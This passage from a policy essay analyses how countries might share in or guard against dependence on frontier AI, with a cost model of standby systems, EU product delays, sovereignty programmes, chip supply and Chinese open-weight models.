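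Military use is the most serious obstacle. Armed forces built their own satellites, so Intelsat could stay commercial, but the same AI model can write software for a bank and find flaws in an enemy's network. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to share such technology, and suggests giving full access only to a few close allies. That would leave most countries in about the same position as now. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many members could stop the technology from spreading.

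Another objection is that a group of governments might be harder to restrain than one. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can step in if a company grows too powerful, but no higher authority can do the same when a government runs the project. Other countries could still restrain a single government by threatening to withhold parts for chips. If those countries joined the project, that check would weaken, and the countries left outside would have even less power to object.

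MacAskill tentatively supports the plan, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Of the alternatives, he most wants to avoid a project run by one country. Barnett and Scher describe such a project as a US race for unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and list breaking international norms among its drawbacks. Allies would have good reason to prefer a minority vote under the plan to a project like that, but perhaps not to buying from private companies, as they can today.

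### Benefit-sharing agreements

A government that nationalised its AI industry could keep full ownership and promise other countries a share of the money or guaranteed access. The United States would give up less this way than under joint ownership, but the other countries, unlike Intelsat's members, would have no votes and would depend on the owner to keep its word.

The fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement was a kind of benefit-sharing agreement, but it let one side decide what was fair. A better agreement would fix a percentage, specify who calculates it, and have congressional approval. Even then, Congress could repeal it or a president could withdraw. The receiving countries would be safer if the shares were held in an independent fund abroad that paid out without an annual vote in Washington.

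American politics is the bigger obstacle. A president would have to tell voters that part of their AI dividend was going to foreigners, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Countries with something to offer in return, such as chip machinery or a promise not to build rival models, would probably get a deal, while poor countries with nothing to offer would have to rely on American generosity.

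### Taxes where customers live

A country can raise some revenue from AI without anyone else's consent by taxing AI sales to its own residents. Since 2020, Britain has charged some online businesses 2 per cent of the revenue they earn from British users, though the tax covers search engines, social media and marketplaces, not chatbots. A government can also require local customers to withhold part of each payment to a foreign supplier and send it to the tax office. Nayebi lists this among the ways a state can capture AI rents.

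Such a tax would raise very little now. If a third of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from abroad, a 3 per cent tax in every foreign country would have raised about $160 million, or 2 cents for each person outside the United States. A developer would also pass part of the tax on to its customers, as the licensed companies did with the per-subscriber fee in the earlier example.

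The US government treats foreign taxes on digital services as attacks on American companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3 per cent digital services tax, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Trump was acting on behalf of private companies. If the US government owned the AI developer, a foreign tax on it would reduce the government's own revenue, and the government could respond by cutting off the service. It might also claim the tax exemption that governments commonly give each other's official income, although that exemption does not usually cover commercial income.

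## Strict control at home or reliance on foreign AI: the choice for other countries

A country with no frontier developer can still gain some control over AI by passing strict rules on what companies may sell there or by funding a publicly owned system. But a foreign supplier that dislikes the rules may withhold its products, and a home-built system may be weaker than the best foreign ones. If the country instead accepts the best foreign systems as they are, its hospitals and companies get better tools, but another government can interrupt the supply, as the US government did in June 2026.

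Many governments mix these approaches. The European Union regulates American AI companies strictly and also depends on them heavily. Its rules give it some protection against harmful products, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, but the EU cannot stop the US government from blocking sales of American models there.

### A model of the choice

Suppose an imaginary country gains $10 billion a year from the best foreign AI, after paying for it. Zero would mean having no AI at all. Let p be the chance that a foreign government cuts the country off in any given year. The country has three options, with average yearly gains in billions of dollars:

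- Full reliance yields 10 − 40p. A cut-off costs $40 billion, four times the normal yearly gain, because banks, hospitals and factories have built their work around the foreign system and cannot quickly go back.
- Reliance with a standby yields 9.5 − 10p. The country spends $0.5 billion a year on keeping a second system ready that no foreign government can switch off, and a cut-off then costs $10 billion.
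- A national system yields 5.5. It costs more and does less than the foreign one, but nobody abroad can interrupt it.

The standby is better than full reliance when

9.5 − 10p > 10 − 40p, so 30p > 0.5, and p > 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent.

The national system is better than the standby when

5.5 > 9.5 − 10p, so p > 0.4, or 40 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Full reliance | Reliance with a standby | National system |
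|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.7% | 9.3 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 11.25% | 5.5 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 40% | −6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | −10.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A national system becomes worth more than full reliance at 11.25 per cent, but by then the standby is worth much more than either. The national system would be the best of the three only if the country expected a cut-off about every two and a half years.

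The table shows averages, and a government may care more about the worst year. In a year with a cut-off, full reliance leaves the country $30 billion worse off than if it had no AI, while the standby leaves it $0.5 billion worse off. A cautious government might therefore pay for a standby even if it put the risk of a cut-off below 1.7 per cent. A standby could also lower that risk, because threatening a country that would lose $10 billion gives less leverage than threatening one that would lose $40 billion.

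### Which numbers are guesses

Every input in the model is a guess, including the $10 billion. The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Changed guess | Standby beats full reliance above | National system beats standby above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40% |
| The standby costs $1.5 billion a year | 5% | 30% |
| A cut-off costs $20 billion even with a standby | 2.5% | 20% |
| A cut-off costs only $15 billion without a standby | 10% | 40% |
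| The national system yields $8.5 billion | 1.7% | 10% |

Some kind of standby would still be justified under most of these changes. They could more easily weaken the case against a national system, because that case depends on how far such a system would lag behind the best ones.

History gives us little evidence about p, the yearly chance of a cutoff. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since, no government has cut an ally off from all foreign AI. The chance of four years without a cutoff would be about 93 per cent if p were 1.7 per cent, and still about 6 per cent if p were 50 per cent.

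The June order was much milder than the modelled cut-off. If older models are worth a tenth less, losing only the newest ones for 18 days would cost the imaginary country about $50 million. Even one such episode every year would not justify a standby costing $0.5 billion. The argument for a standby depends on the risk of something worse, such as a long ban on every American model during a trade dispute.

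### AI products withheld from the European Union

The best evidence on what users lose under strict rules comes from Europe, where several companies have delayed or withheld AI products and blamed the rules.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks | Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
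| Bard, Google's first chatbot, 2023 | Arrived two months after its release in about 180 countries | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's Llama models that read images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Reached iPhones just under five months late | The Digital Markets Act |
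| Siri AI, 2026 | Unavailable on iPhones and iPads, with no start date | The Digital Markets Act |

The EU delay of Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant, shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that regulators would make it give any AI assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases. Apple had offered to build an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features safely, and to phase it in over 18 months while selling Siri AI, but the Commission refused.

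Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account, saying that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, no other AI assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

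Both accounts can be true. Apple could have launched Siri AI on the Commission's terms but judged them worse than not launching. It also has an interest in blaming the DMA, since it had called for the law to be repealed or scaled back the year before (Fortune, 2025). Google has responded differently to a similar demand. In July 2026 the Commission ordered it to open Android features, including voice activation and permission to act in other apps, to competing assistants. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, but Android phones still come with its own assistant, Gemini.

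Apple's delay is also narrower than it sounds, because EU users can run Siri AI on a Mac. Macs got the assistant in September, but the phone restriction was still in force in a later test version of the iPhone software, according to the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. A Bloomberg journalist cited in Heute's *Apple-KI* puts the European launch in late March 2027 at the earliest. Many Europeans would have gained little at first anyway, because the assistant worked fully only in American English.

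British iPhone owners get Siri AI but Chinese owners do not, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Its availability in Britain suggests that EU law, or Apple's reaction to it, caused the delay in the EU, rather than a technical problem with selling the product in Europe.

The delays in the table came mainly from privacy and competition law. None resulted from a rule requiring models to pass a safety test before release, so they are weak evidence of how much delay such a rule would cause. The table also leaves out the many products that reached Europe on time. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, went on sale worldwide in June.

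In the model, if better products raise the value of AI by 25 per cent a year, a country that received every product five months late would gain about $9.1 billion a year instead of $10 billion. If the delay affected only a tenth of its AI use, it would lose about $90 million a year.

A rule that causes delays can also make a cut-off less damaging. If phones gave rival assistants the same access as Siri, users could switch more easily when one supplier disappeared. If that reduced the cost of a cut-off from $40 billion to $35 billion, the expected saving would exceed the $90 million once the yearly chance of a cut-off passed 1.8 per cent. But regulators would have to require reliable access, and Apple may be right that careless access would help thieves.

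### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is an obvious backup for a country that relies on foreign AI. Once the country has its own copy, the developer cannot switch it off, and the country can use it without sending anyone's data abroad.

The main drawback is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about three months in October 2025, so open-weight models do not seem to be catching up.

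Open-weight models lag by more than the average in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about photographs of furniture assembly. The lag in cyber operations was six to seven months in October 2026. Public tests may also understate the lag, since some comparisons that use private questions find lags almost twice as long.

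A model a few months behind the best can still do valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but they judge two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

These findings affect the guess used in the model for a national system. The $5.5 billion figure suits a country that trains its own model from scratch. A country that relied mainly on open-weight models would get each advance about four months late, which at 25 per cent annual growth would reduce the benefit from $10 billion to $9.3 billion. If hosting the models cost $0.8 billion a year more than buying the foreign service, the yield would be $8.5 billion, as shown in the last row of the sensitivity table.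 The open-weight system would then beat the standby once the chance of a cut-off passed 10 per cent.

Hosting is expensive because the models are huge. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so loading one copy would take at least 20 chips, and running it would probably take 24, or three standard eight-chip servers. At $25,000 a chip, those 24 would cost $600,000.

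A standby budget of $0.5 billion a year comes to $2 billion over the roughly four years that the chips stay useful. If half of that went on buildings, electricity and staff, the other half would buy 40,000 chips, enough to run about 1,700 copies of a model. If each copy could handle 100 requests at once, the standby could handle about 170,000. That might be enough for ministries, hospitals and power companies in an emergency, but not for everyone who uses a chatbot at work. A standby for the whole economy would cost more, and at $1.5 billion a year it would be worth the money only if the chance of a cut-off were above 5 per cent.

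A downloaded model is also useless as a standby if nobody can switch to it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, Tran (2026) writes that an organisation leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and retrain its staff. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for the workable alternatives an organisation still has after committing to one technology. A hospital could keep its alternatives workable by running on the standby for a few days each year, much as it tests its emergency generators.

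The standby should also run outside American cloud services. The Cairo Review article on nationalisation suggests that cloud providers may become quasi-regulators of frontier AI, given that Amazon helped bring about the June order. An open-weight model on Amazon's servers would be as exposed to an order as a closed one.

Open-weight models also weaken a government's control over AI at home. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A government with strict licensing can forbid companies to sell such a model, but it cannot stop criminals abroad from downloading it.

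### Europe's sovereignty package

The EU has the most ambitious programme for reducing its dependence on foreign AI. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order, the Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for it by saying that Europe could not depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and energy grids (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

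The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in the energy sector. The main sums are €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres called gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future, a think tank that supports open and public digital systems, points out in *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) that these are mostly targets for investment the EU hopes to attract, not budgets.

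The sums total €422 billion, though some of the projects may overlap. Spread over ten years, that would be about €94 a year for each EU resident, and private investors would pay a large part of it.

The cloud law would sort services for public bodies into four levels of sovereignty. The table combines descriptions from *Cloud*, a German magazine article on the draft, and Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center.

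| Level | Main requirement | Could American cloud companies qualify? | Expected share of public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | Yes | 70% |
| 2 | No government outside the EU can switch the service off remotely | Yes, through ventures that European companies control | 20% |
| 3 | Supplier based and controlled in the EU | Only if the Commission grants an exception | 9% |
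| 4 | Full EU control | No | 1% |

Under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, American companies could keep up to 90 per cent of the data. The 70 per cent at level 1 would have to be stored in Europe but would have no protection against a foreign order to stop the service. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the law would probably preserve the status quo. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU cloud market, according to a Commission figure in Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*.

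The Commission left out a requirement for public bodies to buy European, partly to avoid American retaliation, according to Blancato. Dependence thus also reduces Europe's control because fear of the supplier's government can stop a law from being written. France wants to favour European suppliers, while Germany prefers a more open approach. The proposed fast-track zones for data centres are also open to American companies, which could strengthen those companies' position.

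The law is still a proposal. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records complaints from mostly non-European organisations that the law discriminates against foreign suppliers. The two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the law want to go further than the Commission. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), their draft report of 11 November calls for common standards and accredited auditors, so that suppliers cannot choose the most lenient national authority. One of the two members, Reinier van Lanschot, says European cloud companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies.

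The Commission seems to be giving up on competing at the frontier. It announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as places to train the most advanced models, and opened a €20 billion call for them in July 2026. *Cloud* recounts that in September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and emphasised specialised models for industry. That is a sensible aim if foreign suppliers stay available. If they don't, Europe will need another way to run its industrial applications.

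### Smaller national programmes

Other governments have spent much less than the EU hopes to raise, and have chosen different forms of ownership.

**Britain** treats data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Kalash notes, and has put public money into computers and chips. It spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 and uses 5,448 Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the government promised up to £100 million to be the first customer for AI chips from British companies. The companies would get income without giving up shares, but they would probably have the chips made in Taiwan. Keeping successful chip designers under British ownership has been harder still. SoftBank, a Japanese group, controls Arm and bought Graphcore, Britain's best-known maker of AI chips, in 2024.

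**India** approved its IndiaAI programme in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. OpenAI now spends that much in less than six days. The programme pays part of the cost of computing and gave Sarvam, a private developer in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips to train a national model. In return, the state would take a small shareholding in Sarvam. Kalash thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that the state can claim part of a company whose value its computing helped to create.

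**Switzerland** has gone furthest towards public ownership. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data, methods and parameters. The wider research initiative behind it had about 20 million Swiss francs in grants, plus time on a national supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. Apertus performed roughly like Meta's models of the previous year, more than a year behind the frontier. It supports over a thousand languages and researchers can inspect it completely, but it was never likely to replace Claude or ChatGPT in a large company.

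**The Gulf states** use state wealth to invest in the foreign AI industry and build data centres at home. Emirati and Saudi investors have a right to income from their stakes in American developers, but no shareholder in xAI or OpenAI can overrule the US Commerce Department. Local data centres would give the two countries more protection if they could also run their own or open-weight models there.

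**France** relies largely on Mistral, a private developer founded in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the chip-machine maker ASML, which took a stake of about 11 per cent. The French state influences Mistral mainly through public contracts and a small stake held by its investment bank. Mistral publishes many of its models as open weights, so foreign customers can keep copies. But it planned its first large data centre around 18,000 chips from Nvidia, a US company.

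| Programme | Owners | Money | Source of the main AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU package | Mostly private companies, some of them American | Targets of about €422 billion, largely private | United States and Asia |
| British chips and computers | Private chip designers; publicly funded supercomputers | Up to £100 million for chips and £225 million for Isambard-AI | Nvidia |
| IndiaAI and Sarvam | Private, with a reported small state stake | About $1.25 billion over five years | Nvidia |
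| Apertus | Public universities | About 20 million francs, plus computer time | Nvidia |
| Gulf funds | States | Billions of dollars, including $3 billion in xAI | Nvidia, under US licences |
| Mistral | Private investors, with a small state-bank holding | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | Nvidia |

The programmes differ greatly in ownership, but nearly all use the same chip supplier. Public ownership of Apertus lets the Swiss decide what it is trained on and who may use it, but it does not secure the next generation of hardware.

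### Dependence on foreign chips

The EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The first Chips Act, in force since 2023, subsidised factories but did not create enough demand for their chips. The second would help manufacturers find customers and support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato expects only a modest increase in manufacturing, because Europe's share of world production has stayed at 8 to 10 per cent since the 1990s. He thinks Europe has a better chance of designing specialised AI chips.

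The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on closed models also covered chips, and it would have treated some friendly countries better than others. It would have let 18 allies, including Britain, France and Germany, buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including Switzerland, India, Poland and the Gulf states, would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule and began negotiating with individual buyers instead. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met American security and reporting requirements.

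Losing access to new chips does less immediate harm than losing access to a model, because chips already installed keep working for years. A chip ban would hurt a national developer more than a standby system, because the developer needs new chips to train its next model, while the standby only has to run an existing one.

If the government that cuts off foreign models also stops selling chips, and the chip ban costs the national system $3 billion that year, the system's yield falls to 5.5 − 3p. It then beats the standby only when 7p > 4, which means p must be above 57 per cent instead of 40. The more closely the two kinds of cut-off are linked, the less a country gains from training its own models on imported chips.

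### Do Chinese models end dependence?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A country that ran Kimi K3 on its own computers would end its dependence in the narrow sense that it would no longer need Washington's permission to use a capable model, and Beijing could not take the downloaded copy back. For the same reason, bans on Chinese apps are different from bans on Chinese models. When Italy blocked the DeepSeek app in 2025, its regulator was worried about personal data going to China, but a copy of the model on an Italian server need not send any there.

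The country would still depend on China for the next version. Chinese developers publish their models by choice, and their government has much stronger powers over them than Washington has over Anthropic. Beijing could tell them to stop if the models became militarily valuable or if it wanted a concession from another country. If the value of the newest model grows by 25 per cent a year, a model four months behind the frontier is worth about 93 per cent as much as the newest one. A year after publication stopped, the country's model would be 16 months behind and worth about 74 per cent as much. This gradual loss would give the country time to look for another source.

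Trust is a harder problem, because even when a model's parameters are public, nobody can yet tell from them everything the model will do. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planned this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow official views. Buyers can test for such faults and retrain the model only if they have the engineers to do so.

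A country that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware still depends on American export policy for its next data centre. It could buy chips from Huawei instead, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules. The country might also end up relying on China alone for its model, chips and maintenance, which would replace dependence on the American government with dependence on the Chinese one.

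Using suppliers from more than one country gives better protection. A country could buy the best American service for daily use and keep a tested Chinese or European open-weight model as a standby, on chips it already owned. The US government could then stop the daily service but not the standby. If the standby were Chinese, the most China's government could do is block new versions of it. The standby would still need checking for faults, and its chips would eventually need replacing. Small countries could share those costs, but each would need a guaranteed place in the queue during an emergency.
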